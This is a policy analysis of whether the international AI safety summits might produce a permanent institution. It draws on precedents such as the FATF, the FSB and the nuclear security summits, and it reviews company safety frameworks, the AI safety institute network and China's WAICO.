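The founding text is one short paragraph in the summit's economic declaration, as *Financial Action Task Force Mandate (2012–2020)* points out. The FATF was formally temporary, with its secretariat at the OECD's headquarters, but governments kept renewing its mandate and made it open-ended in 2019. They also widened it from drug money to the proceeds of other serious crimes in 1996, and to terrorist financing after the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to *FATF*, a page from Belgium's financial intelligence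 unit, CTIF-CFI.

The FATF has 40 recommendations, which cover matters such as how banks identify their customers and report suspicious payments. It enforces them through peer reviews, called mutual evaluations:

1. Experts from other countries compare a country's laws with each recommendation. They then visit the country to find out whether the laws work in practice.
2. The FATF's members discuss the experts' draft and agree on the ratings, and the FATF publishes the report.
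3. A country with serious gaps gets some time to close them, normally a year.
4. If it makes too little progress, the FATF can put it on a public "grey list" and give it an action plan. A stricter "black list", which has included Iran and North Korea, asks other countries to take measures against those on it.

The FATF cannot fine anyone, and most of the pressure on listed countries comes from banks. A bank in London that handles payments from a listed country may have to make costly extra checks, and it may decide to drop the customers instead. Governments therefore work hard to get off the list. Pakistan was on the grey list from 2018 to 2022 and had to complete 34 actions to leave it. Regional bodies carry out similar reviews of countries outside the FATF, so rules set by a small group of countries now apply almost everywhere.

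An AI body could copy much of this, with companies that sell advanced chips or rent out computing power playing the part of the banks.

But the FATF has had much less power over its strongest member. In 2016 its assessors gave the United States the lowest possible rating for its rules on finding out who really owns a company, and the FATF has never listed it. The United States is protected because foreign banks can't easily avoid American ones, and the leading AI countries would have the same protection.

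### A financial board in five months

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) was set up the fastest of the four cases, mainly because most of it already existed as the Financial Stability Forum. The G7's finance ministers and central bank governors created the Forum after the East Asian financial crisis of 1997 and 1998 so that national authorities and international financial institutions could discuss risks. It first met in April 1999.

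The G20's leaders held their first summit in November 2008, during the global financial crisis, and called for the Financial Stability Forum to admit more members. By April 2009 they had turned it into the Financial Stability Board (FSB). The BIS press release *Financial Stability Forum re-established as the Financial Stability Board* (2009) lists the changes. The G20 countries that were not yet members could join, as could Spain and the European Commission. The secretariat in Basel grew and got a full-time secretary general. Members promised to apply international financial standards and to accept regular peer reviews.

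The number of seats a member has in the FSB's main decision-making body depends partly on the size of its economy and financial markets. This could suit an AI body because it gives the countries with the most at stake more weight without giving them a veto.

The FSB worked for almost four years before it took a legal form. In November 2011 the G20 asked for it to have a more lasting basis, and in January 2013 it became a not-for-profit association under Swiss law, according to the FSB's history. If governments had insisted on a treaty in 2009, they might still have been negotiating when the crisis ended.

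This is a good argument for setting up a modest organisation for AI before it seems urgent. Leaders in a crisis have little time to design an organisation, but they can quickly enlarge an existing one. The semi-permanent core team that Velasco and colleagues recommended for the AI summits could serve this purpose, even if at first it did little more than keep records and prepare meetings.

### The nuclear summits that ended

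President Obama hosted the first Nuclear Security Summit in Washington in April 2010. Others followed in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016. The summits addressed how to stop terrorists from getting nuclear material.

The nuclear security summits achieved a good deal without an organisation. Leaders wanted something to announce, and *Some reflections on nuclear security diplomacy* cites an expert's view that this led some countries to write their first national nuclear security policy. Countries made voluntary pledges and reported their progress at later meetings. Shortly after the last summit, an important 2005 amendment to the treaty on protecting nuclear material finally had enough ratifications to enter into force.

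By then interest was declining. Russia stayed away in 2016, and an opinion article in The Japan Times (2016) argued that each summit after the first had brought diminishing returns. In The White House's *Nuclear Security Summit 2016 Communiqué* (2016), the leaders announced the end of the summits "in this format". They adopted action plans to support five existing bodies: the IAEA, the UN, Interpol and two partnerships against the spread of dangerous weapons and materials. Forty governments also formed a contact group to keep their officials in touch.

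The handover went badly. Nearly four years later, Roth and Bunn found in *Assessing Progress on Nuclear Security Action Plans* that the plans had mostly endorsed what the five bodies were already doing, and that only a fraction of the new items had been carried out. Annual spending by the IAEA's nuclear security division had fallen from €38 million to €24 million. When ministers met at the IAEA in December 2016, they read out five-minute statements and had no real discussion. The contact group kept meeting but moved slowly because it lacked the summits' deadlines and access to leaders.

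Interpol did better, making progress in all four areas of its plan, which its staff had helped to write and used as a guide. Even so, Roth and Bunn found that none of the five had taken over the summits' role of deciding what to do next.

Part of the problem was that the summit countries did not control the organisations they gave the work to. The IAEA had many members that Obama and the later hosts had not invited, and some objected to a programme they had no say in. The AI summits could easily repeat this mistake. If a small group of governments wrote a plan for the UN or the OECD to carry out, the other members would have good reason to ignore it.

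Ending the nuclear security summits without founding a new body was not necessarily a failure, since the IAEA already worked on nuclear security and a second agency might have duplicated its work. Tobey (2016), in *Descending From the Summit*, called the circumstances that led to the summits unusual, if not unique, and expected the summits' voluntary pledges and progress reports to last. But Tobey thought leaders would have to stay involved, because nobody can solve nuclear security permanently. The same is true of AI, where each new generation of models brings new risks.

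### Four tests for AI

The cases suggest that four conditions may help a summit series produce an organisation: a crisis, a small core of capable states, a narrow task and an earlier body to build on.

The record best fits the view that summit series become organisations after a crisis. The FSB followed a crash that hurt every large economy, and the CSCE got its staff when Europe's Cold War division collapsed. The FATF fits less well, because the drug trade behind it was more a growing problem than a crisis. The nuclear summits, which did not become an organisation, dealt with a widely feared attack that never came. AI is closer to the nuclear case so far. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was a serious warning, but it did not cause the leading governments losses comparable to those of 2008.

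The FATF and the forum that became the FSB both began with a small core of capable states, the G7 and a few others. Velasco and colleagues suggested a core group of 16 members for the AI summits, the same number the FATF started with. It would consist of the European Union and 15 countries, including the United States and China. A group of that size is manageable, but the G7 countries were allies and could start without their rivals. An AI group would either leave out China, one of the two most important countries, or have to overcome the kind of rivalry that held up the CSCE.

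The AI summits are weakest on having a **narrow task**, because their hosts have kept adding subjects. They could still give a permanent staff one job, such as collecting reports of serious incidents. The FATF is an encouraging precedent because it began with drug money and broadened its work only after it had proved useful.

AI has several candidates for **an earlier body**, but each has a drawback. The OECD already hosts the secretariat of the Global Partnership on AI, but China is not an OECD member. China was also outside the network of AI safety institutes when Velasco and colleagues wrote their memo. Because the UN includes everyone, the summit countries could not reshape it as quickly as the G20 reshaped the Financial Stability Forum.

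These conditions are plausible, but the cases don't establish them. The CSCE had 35 members and discussed everything from armies to human rights, so a small core and a narrow task can't be necessary. The nuclear summits had a narrow task and the IAEA to build on, so those two conditions together can't be enough. The remaining condition, a crisis, fits all four cases only if the drug trade counts as one.

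Even a condition that matched all four outcomes would be weak evidence. If a coin toss decided whether each condition was present in each case, any one condition would match all four outcomes one time in 16, and at least one of the four conditions would do so about 23 per cent of the time.

### How international organisations are born, decay and die

Larger studies avoid some of these problems, although they mostly cover formal organisations and ask different questions.

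Johnson (2014) found that staff of existing international organisations took part in negotiating about two-thirds of the intergovernmental organisations that exist today. For example, officials at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization proposed a body like the World Food Programme in 1946, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The officials tried again 14 years later, and the United States embraced the idea.

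The two-thirds figure overstates the officials' influence because it includes cases in which they only provided secretarial help. But it still suggests that the AI summits are at a disadvantage, since they have no permanent officials who could keep a rejected proposal alive for 14 years, while the UN and the OECD have plenty. Officials from one of those bodies may well design any AI organisation that appears, and states might then have less control over it. Johnson explains in Duck of Minerva's *The Agency of Multilateral Organizations* that such offshoots of existing bodies, including the IPCC, are less likely to give states vetoes and other formal means of control.

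States now seem to prefer informal arrangements. Vabulas and Snidal found that the creation of formal organisations has levelled off while informal ones multiply. Roger and Rowan (2022), in *The New Terrain of Global Governance*, found that informal organisations are about the same size as formal ones but have more fragmented membership.

An organisation that formally exists may also do very little. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) examined 70 international economic organisations over the period 1948 to 2013. About 52 per cent were alive, 10 per cent were dead and 38 per cent were "zombies", Gray's term for organisations that keep their offices and hold some meetings but make little progress towards their goals.

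Gray distinguished living organisations from zombies using a standard formula that predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies, the distance between them and links such as a shared language. If the formula predicts $10 billion of trade among an organisation's members and they trade only $8 billion, the organisation counts as a zombie, however often it meets. The test is reasonable for bodies that exist to promote trade, but it can miss other work. A West African economic community in the study did little for trade and later became good at peacekeeping.

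Gray found that organisations are more likely to stay active if they can attract good staff and let them act independently. The Caribbean trade organisation CARICOM put its secretariat in Guyana when the country was fairly prosperous. Guyana then became poorer and more dangerous, and the secretariat had trouble filling senior posts. An AI body would find hiring harder, because AI companies can pay the people it needs far more than any government does.

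Rotating leadership is another weak point. The Arab Maghreb Union, a group of North African countries, stopped meeting in 1994 because Libya refused to take its turn as president. Its members did not all meet again until 2012. The AI summits also depend on the next host, so one government could interrupt them by changing its mind.

States founded 561 intergovernmental organisations between 1815 and 2005, not counting those that other organisations created. By 2015, 218 of them (39 per cent) no longer existed. Some of these had only been reorganised, as successors replaced 61 and another 40 merged with or joined other bodies. Members formally dissolved 58 and let 48 gradually become inactive.

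The organisations that ended had lasted 23 years on average. Only 47, about 8 per cent of all those founded, ended within their first ten years, so a new AI organisation would probably survive its first decade. Technical and scientific organisations last longer than security organisations, and global ones last longer than regional ones. A worldwide body that set testing standards would therefore have better prospects than a small alliance that policed dangerous models.

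In *What Kills International Organizations?*, which uses data from 1815 to 2016, the Cambridge political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni identifies external shocks as a leading factor in these deaths. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that the risk of death rises with the share of members that leave, but that organisations tend to survive when the dominant country in a region withdraws. Many such countries later return. If this also holds for global organisations, an AI organisation could outlast an American withdrawal, though it might have little influence over American companies while the United States was outside it.

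These figures describe organisations that governments had already founded. They leave out every series of meetings that did not lead to one, so none of them gives the chance that the AI summits will produce an organisation.

### How the base rate changes with the comparison

Three of the four series led to a standing institution, a rate of 75 per cent. With so few cases, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the base rate runs from about 19 to 99 per cent. That interval assumes the four were picked at random, but they are well-known cases with the same bias towards survivors as the IAEA example.

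The answer also depends on what counts as a success. The G7 and the G20 each created a separate body but still have no secretariat of their own. The OSCE, the FATF and the FSB have no founding treaty.

Adding cases changes the figures again. The BRICS countries, which have held summits since 2009, signed a treaty in 2014 to create the New Development Bank. A series of conferences on cyberspace resembles the AI summits even more closely. It began in London in 2011, moved to Budapest, Seoul and The Hague, and ended in New Delhi in 2017. In 2015 it launched the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which has its own secretariat and still helps countries improve their cybersecurity.

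| What counts as a success | Original four series | With BRICS and the cyberspace conferences |
|---|---|---|
| The series led to a standing institution of any kind | 3 of 4 (75%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| The series itself acquired a permanent staff | 1 of 4 (25%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| The main body it produced has a founding treaty | 0 of 4 (0%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |

A forecaster could also count individual summits instead of whole series. The G7 leaders have held about 50 yearly summits, and one of them created the FATF. If no other G7 summit created an organisation, the rate would be about 2 per cent per summit, or about 4 per cent across the two AI summits due in 2027 and 2028.

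The broadest comparison would include every informal organisation. Researchers have identified 260 since 1925, but we would also need to know how many later became formal. The rate would be 5 per cent if 13 did and 20 per cent if 52 did. Vabulas and Snidal's finding that informal bodies usually stay informal suggests that the rate is closer to 5 per cent.

The AI summits therefore seem much more likely to produce a small body with a limited job than to turn into a treaty organisation. The cases can't support a more exact estimate, partly because some series that look like failures may only be slow. In 1989, for example, the CSCE had been running for 16 years and had not yet produced an organisation.

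## What the AI summits have produced, 2023 to 2026

The four AI summits held so far have produced a few small structures and many more texts and promises. The distinction matters because a government can sign a text without changing what it does, and a company can make a promise that nobody checks.

| Summit | Main text and who signed it | Main promises | What has lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | Bletchley Declaration: 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | To work together on the risks of frontier AI | The International AI Safety Report |
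| Seoul, 2024 | Seoul Declaration: ten countries and the EU, without China | Companies would publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit | The network of AI safety institutes, and most of the frameworks |
| Paris, 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI: about 60 countries, including China but not the United States or the United Kingdom | Few on safety | Current AI, a foundation |
| New Delhi, 2026 | New Delhi Declaration: 87 countries, including the United States and China, the EU and a UN fund | Voluntary initiatives | Too early to tell |

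### Bletchley Park and a shared description of the risk

In the Bletchley Declaration, governments agreed that the most capable AI models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Velasco and colleagues call it the first international declaration on the safety of advanced AI. The declaration contained no deadlines or measurable duties, so a signatory could hardly break it. Its main value was that the United States and China both signed the same description of the problem.

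On the second day a smaller group of leaders, without China, agreed on a further statement about testing models. So the British hosts had already found that a wide group could agree on general language, but more specific plans needed a smaller group.

### What companies promised in Seoul

Governments did less in Seoul than companies did. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed a separate ministerial statement, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, notes that China did not join the declaration but did not rule out taking part later. The UK government said ministers hoped to develop proposals on severe AI risks in time for the Paris summit.

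The companies' promises, called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, were much more specific. Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed at the summit, and four joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it would manage severe risks from its models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the results. A typical framework works like this:

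1. The company chooses which dangers to watch for. The most common are biological weapons, cyber attacks and AI that automates AI research.
2. It sets a threshold for each danger. One of Anthropic's was a model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training to obtain and use a weapon of mass destruction.
3. It tests new models against the thresholds, usually before release and sometimes during training.
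4. If a model reaches a threshold, the company protects the weights more carefully and restricts what people can do with the model.
5. If those measures are not enough, the company stops deploying the model or stops developing it.

As the last and most demanding step in the Seoul commitments, the signatories agreed to give up a model in extreme cases, however much they had spent on it.

### How many companies kept the promise

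The companies had until the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025, to meet their commitments. A civil society tracker published after the deadline found that six companies had fully met them, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine leading companies in July. Two of the nine,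 DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, had never signed.

Twelve of the 20 companies published frameworks, which is a respectable result for a promise with no penalty, but publishing a document is the easy part. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent.

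Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that this standard may be too strict for an industry that has managed such risks for only a few years. They also scored what companies wrote, which may differ from what the companies do. But a company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every point would have scored 54 per cent, so the strict standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

Vague wording was often the problem. Companies wrote that they "may consider" a step or would take it "as appropriate", so outsiders cannot tell whether they have kept their word. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept.

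The signatories have done worst at keeping their promise to halt development and deployment in extreme cases. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine frameworks and for halting development in eight. All 20 signatories had agreed to both, but only six had written both into a published policy. By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute. All four were among the eight companies with conditions for halting development. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do.

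The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stronger AI safety rules, so some readers will discount its grades. But the retreat fits the earlier example of two states choosing safety rules. A company that pauses alone falls behind those that continue, and signing the Seoul commitments did not change that. An older set of voluntary promises shows a similar pattern. A study cited in *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update to the main report, found that companies did best on measures such as watermarking AI content and worst on securing their model weights, which is harder.

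The frameworks now have some legal force. Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires a framework. Velasco and colleagues say this code built on the summit commitments. California's law SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what counts as a violation. The summits' most lasting product may therefore be the idea of these frameworks, which legislators elsewhere turned into law.

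### The network of AI safety institutes

The governments' most lasting achievement in Seoul was the agreement that led to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network began work in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, according to its mission statement (2024). Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members.

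The members ran their first joint test in time for the launch. British, American and Singaporean experts led the test, which used Meta's Llama 3.1 model. Later tests covered AI agents and more languages. One purpose of the testing was to find out whether institutes that test the same model get the same results.

Institutes testing the same model can easily get different results. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task 20 per cent of the time. An institute that lets it try once will report a success rate of about 20 per cent, while one that allows ten independent tries and counts any success will report about 89 per cent, because the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or 11 per cent. A government that read only one of these reports could badly misjudge the model, and two governments could not agree on a threshold until they had agreed on how to test for it.

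In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom took over as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the new name reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name also dropped the word "safety", as the titles of the summits had already done.

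The work seems to have changed less than the name. In 2026 the members met in Seoul and finished their first best-practice guidance, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It covers how independent testers should choose benchmarks, make results comparable and handle *capability elicitation*, which means drawing out a model's best performance so that a test doesn't understate what the model can do. The Canadian institute has also written about how much evaluators should publish, since details of tests for biological or cyber dangers could help an attacker. The members plan to work on AI agents next.

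The network has no founding treaty and no power over companies, and its experts work for their own governments, so it falls short of a standing institution. But it has continued through two changes of summit host, and its members still do technical work together. Any plan for an AI body that tests models or collects incident reports could start from the network if the problem of China's absence were solved.

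### Two declarations after Seoul

The French hosts invited about 90 countries to Paris. Safety remained on the programme, but as part of one of the five themes, as GovAI's *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* explained beforehand.

A draft of the Paris summit's statement leaked before the summit ended. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the draft as vague, with no firm commitments and only the slightest reference to the aims of the Bletchley Park summit. The article also cites a report in The Times that the United States had insisted on leaving out any mention of the United Nations, existential risk and AI's effects on the environment. JD Vance, the American vice-president, then told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

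Neither the United States, which has the most advanced AI companies, nor the United Kingdom, which had started the summit series, signed the third summit's final statement, though China did. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security.

The Paris summit produced one new organisation, Current AI, a foundation that supports AI as a public good. Partnership on AI, a non-profit group whose members include AI companies, reported its launch. Current AI is not an intergovernmental body and does not oversee anyone.

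Support for the summit declaration recovered in New Delhi. 86 countries and two international organisations had backed it when the Indian government released it (The National, 2026), and one more country joined later. The United States and China were among the original 86. The signatories called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI but made no concrete commitment to regulate it, according to an AFP report in Aletihad, *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026).

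Before the summit, the Future of Life Institute (2026) expected it to advance plans for a joint laboratory, or "CERN for AI", but the summit's declaration was voluntary and could not create one. The money went mainly into business. India expects more than $200 billion of investment over two years (Khaleej Times, *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*), and American technology companies announced many new deals at the summit.

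### Did the summits lose their focus?

The Global Network Initiative's *From Delhi to Geneva* (2026) describes the summits as moving "from safety, to action, to impact". Some observers see this as a loss of focus, and others as a broadening of support.

The argument that the summits have lost focus is that frontier AI needs attention from a few governments and companies, and every new subject takes some of it away. Velasco and colleagues warned in 2025 that an agenda covering AI in general could draw the series into wider disputes, such as how to regulate social media. The record since then partly supports them. The most specific safety promises in the table are still those from Seoul, and the Paris draft that RUSI described barely reflected even the governments' own plan to prepare proposals on severe risks.

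Supporters of the change point out that New Delhi was the first summit outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The Global Network Initiative and the Centre for Communications Governance, an Indian research centre, brought nearly 50 academics and campaigners from developing countries to the summit. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) described the summit as evidence of new leadership from poorer countries. Most governments will never build a frontier model, so a meeting only about the dangers of such models gives them little reason to attend.

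Good evidence about what governments want comes from the UN, which received more than 1,500 written submissions before its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank building up countries' skills and resources first, while most other groups put safety first. Inviting more governments to a summit will therefore tend to reduce discussion of safety, whoever hosts it.

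Both readings are partly right, but the loss of focus is easier to show. The New Delhi signatories have not yet had to pay for anything or accept any rule, so we don't know how firm their support is. That would matter a great deal if they were later asked to join an institution. The wider base of support also consists mainly of governments. The Centre for Communications Governance complains that campaigners and academics still have limited say in agendas and outcomes.

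### Would companies have acted anyway?

Velasco and colleagues credit the summits fairly freely with what followed them, writing that the meetings pushed companies to give safety a higher priority and gave their safety teams more influence. They may be right, but they are not neutral, because one of the main authors led the British government's work on the Bletchley summit.

No one can observe the same years without summits. Some comparisons within the record are still useful, at least for the companies' frameworks:

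- **Companies that acted earlier.** Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit, and the commitments drew on them. The summit can have caused at most nine of the 12.
- **Timing.** More than half of the companies with frameworks announced them in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025*. The Paris deadline fell that February, which suggests that it hurried some of them along.
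- **Chinese companies.** None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework by late 2025, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which did not sign, had not published one either. Signing made no visible difference.
- **Another voluntary scheme.** The G7's Hiroshima process asks AI companies to answer a long questionnaire about their safety practices, and the OECD publishes the answers. Of the six companies in the Future of Life Institute's index that are based in G7 countries, three took part, while five published the framework promised in Seoul.

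The comparison with Hiroshima favours the summits, but it is flawed. European and Californian law now refer to safety frameworks, so companies have had a legal reason to write them that is unrelated to Seoul. There are also few cases, and companies that already planned to publish a framework were probably more willing to sign.

My best reading of this evidence is that the summits sped up publication by companies that were already inclined to publish and had little effect on the rest.

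 The governments' declarations do not allow even this much, because the signatories promised too little for anyone to check.

### Making the summits permanent

A middle option between the present arrangement and a new treaty organisation is to give the summits themselves a lasting structure. Velasco and colleagues developed this option in most detail in their 2025 memo, making one recommendation on each of five design elements and a sixth on links with other bodies.

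| Element | Options they considered | What they recommended | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Fixed rotation, bidding, regional turns, joint hosting | Regions take turns, and countries within each region bid two years ahead | Hosts named up to 2028, without a bidding procedure |
| Secretariat | Host's own staff, a core team, a formal secretariat | A core team that stays on between summits | Still ad hoc |
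| Participants | Host's choice, fixed membership, a mixture, every country | Two tracks with different members | Host still sends the invitations |
| Agenda | Host alone, parallel workstreams, several hosts together, a steering committee | Three successive hosts plan together over several years | Host still decides |
| Frequency | Yearly with working groups, every six months, yearly with interim meetings | A yearly summit, with meetings of ministers and experts in between | Sixteen months between New Delhi and Geneva |
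| Links with other bodies | None listed | Regular contact with the UN and the network of institutes | Some contact |

The plan centers on two tracks. Track 1 would deal only with advanced AI, and its members would be the 16 leading AI powers the memo suggests. The main AI companies would be observers if only governments could be full members. The members would set the agenda and choose the hosts. Track 2 would be open to many more countries and would cover the benefits of AI for the public, and the host would set its agenda.

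This is a sensible answer to the dispute over the summits' direction because it would let the series keep its broad participation and recover its focus. But it would also give most countries a lesser status. Only Track 1 members could bid to host, and Switzerland is not among the 16 that Velasco and colleagues suggested, so under their rules the next summit could not take place in Geneva unless the list changed.

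In the July 2026 update, Velasco and colleagues argued that the series' informal arrangements limited its long-term effect on policy, and they again called for two tracks, a more durable secretariat, a coordinated agenda and separate technical meetings. The clearest progress is that hosts have been named up to 2028. India co-chaired the Paris summit before hosting its own, and the Emirates will co-chair the Geneva summit before hosting theirs, so successive hosts at least work together.

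Hosts have an understandable reason to leave things as they are. The 2025 memo acknowledges that leaders put effort into a summit partly because they can shape it to their own priorities, and that too many rules could weaken the political will the series depends on. A leader may be less willing to fund a summit if a committee has already set the agenda.

The strongest argument for a secretariat comes from what happened after Seoul. The UK government last updated its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline, to add new signatories. Private groups such as METR checked which companies had kept the promise. Two or three permanent officials could have written to the companies that had not published and given ministers a list of them at each summit. That would not have forced Mistral or Z.ai to publish anything, but it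 would have made their silence more awkward.

### What Switzerland plans for Geneva

The Geneva summit will take place at the Palexpo conference centre. Its two priorities are to use AI for prosperity and progress and to make its use safe and responsible. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications says it has kept this framework open enough to accommodate new developments. Governments, companies, researchers and campaigners will be able to discuss the subjects beforehand at a series of events called Road to Geneva. These events resemble the interim meetings that Velasco and colleagues wanted, but they are open consultations rather than working sessions for a core group.

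The published plans do not include a standing institution. The Swiss government expects Fabiola Gianotti, its delegate, to encourage "potential initiatives and outcomes", which could cover almost anything. In May 2026 Swiss officials said they were considering how to institutionalise the series. That is the best sign that the idea is still under discussion, but they have not announced a proposal. Outside groups are also trying to influence the programme. Partnership on AI planned regular calls from spring 2026 to prepare recommendations for the hosts.

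The UN's Global Dialogue meets in New York in May 2027, a month before the summit, and Tanner and colleagues report that its present mandate covers no later meetings. Governments will therefore have to decide the UN forum's future at about the same time as they consider the future of the summits. The timing could help them divide the work between the two, but they could also use each as a reason to do nothing about the other.

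A core team would be the easiest step to agree on in Geneva. As co-chair, the Emirates will already have officials working with the Swiss. Some of those officials could stay on for the 2028 summit, joined by a few Swiss colleagues who keep the records. This would need no treaty and very little money. If the two governments can't agree even on this, a formal secretariat is unlikely to follow soon.

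## AI institutions founded outside the summits

The summits still have no permanent staff, but governments started five other bodies or channels for AI between December 2025 and September 2026. The table compares their roles with the tasks a frontier AI body would have. A dash means the founders have announced no such role.

| | Assessing science | Setting standards | Verifying | Responding to incidents | Sharing benefits |
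|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, a treaty organisation in Shanghai | – | Planned | – | – | Main purpose |
| UN Global Dialogue, a yearly meeting of all UN members | Hears the UN Scientific Panel's reports | Discussion only | – | – | Discussion only |
| US-China incident channel | – | The two sides may compare testing methods | – | Warnings between the two governments | – |
| Pax Silica, a US-led group on supply chains | – | – | A pilot that tracks shipments of chips | – | Trade among partners |
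| AI for Good Commission, a group of leaders and executives | – | – | – | – | Main purpose |

### How WAICO came about

Li Qiang, China's premier, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. President Xi Jinping promoted it that November at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported that the government presented the plan as its response to developing countries that wanted to narrow the digital divide.

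Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, just under a year after Li's proposal. By comparison, almost three years passed between Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech and the adoption of the IAEA's Statute. WAICO was probably quicker because it imposes few obligations on its members and the governments most likely to object did not join.

The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. It aims to promote cooperation and governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The RCC, a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists more practical functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). WAICO would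 harmonise technical standards, help AI products from different countries work together, and support open-source development.

Neither account covers WAICO's governing organs, its voting rules or the number of ratifications it needs, although these will largely determine what it can do. If members decide by consensus, any one of them could block a decision, as Russia has done in the OSCE and the Wassenaar Arrangement. Majority voting would let the other members outvote China, which proposed and hosts the organisation. Votes weighted by computing power would probably leave China in control.

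### Members and absentees

Twelve of the first 29 members were in Asia and ten in Africa, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela joined from Latin America, and Russia, Belarus and Serbia from Europe. Eight more countries signed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Viet Nam. Ministers signed for Brunei and Togo, and diplomats posted to Beijing signed for the other six, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

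That makes 37 countries, and by 9 November China counted 38, so almost all the growth came in the first 15 days after the ceremony. Interest may have faded after that, or the period for joining as a founding member may have ended.

No Western country has joined, including the United States and three of the summits' hosts, the United Kingdom, France and Switzerland. Other governments sent officials to the conference that opened the day after the signing but did not join the organisation. Officials from 102 countries and international organisations attended the conference, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026).

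The American absence from WAICO matters most for verification. Tanner and colleagues cite the UN Scientific Panel's estimate that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. WAICO's members together can therefore have at most about 25 per cent. Even if WAICO had inspectors with full access in every member country, they would miss about three quarters of the computing power that matters most for frontier AI.

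WAICO's membership also makes it harder to share technology. Ho and colleagues suggested that a body distributing advanced AI should exclude states likely to misuse it. China has invited every country to join WAICO, and the founding members include Russia and Iran, which already face American controls on advanced chips. Western governments would find it hard to pool their best technology with these states. WAICO's support for open-source AI raises a similar problem, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public.

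### Does WAICO exist yet?

Xi announced WAICO's establishment on 17 July 2026, and a state news agency titled its report *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). This was premature because no country had yet ratified the agreement.

China became the first to do so on 6 November, when the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress approved the agreement. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun still described WAICO as in preparation, Xinhua reported. Guo said China would work to get the organisation running, with a focus on practical cooperation and training for developing countries.

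The number of ratifications WAICO still needs depends on its threshold for entry into force, which is unpublished. Four more countries have to ratify the agreement if the threshold is five, and 25 more if it is two thirds of the 38 founders. Any forecasting question that requires the organisation to exist in law would depend on this threshold. A delay of a few months would not be a bad sign, since the IAEA's Statute took nine months to enter into force.

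### Is it mostly optics?

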